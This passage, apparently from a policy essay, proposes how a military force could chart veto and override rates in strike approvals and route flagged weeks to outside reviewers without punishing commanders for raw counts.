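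The alarm can also miss a raised threshold, which makes vetoes disappear and may make the override rate look better than ever. The force therefore needs a similar chart of vetoes per hundred strikes. Advance clearances and emergency declarations have to count as overrides. A chart of self-defence claims might have exposed Talon Anvil's habit years before journalists did, if someone outside the cell had kept it. One bad map can also produce thirty vetoes in an afternoon, which violates the assumption that the cases are independent. Reviewers can count such a cluster as one event on the chart, as long as they still look at each override.

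The alarm's main burden in a crisis is the attention it requires, because it will tend to go off in the first days of a major offensive, when officers have little time to spare. It should therefore never automatically stop a strike or suspend anyone's authority. It should require an officer outside the unit to examine ten of that week's overrides within 48 hours and then report to the echelon above. Commanders must not face punishment for the number of overrides alone, or they will leave wrong vetoes in place to keep it down, or record overrides as something else.
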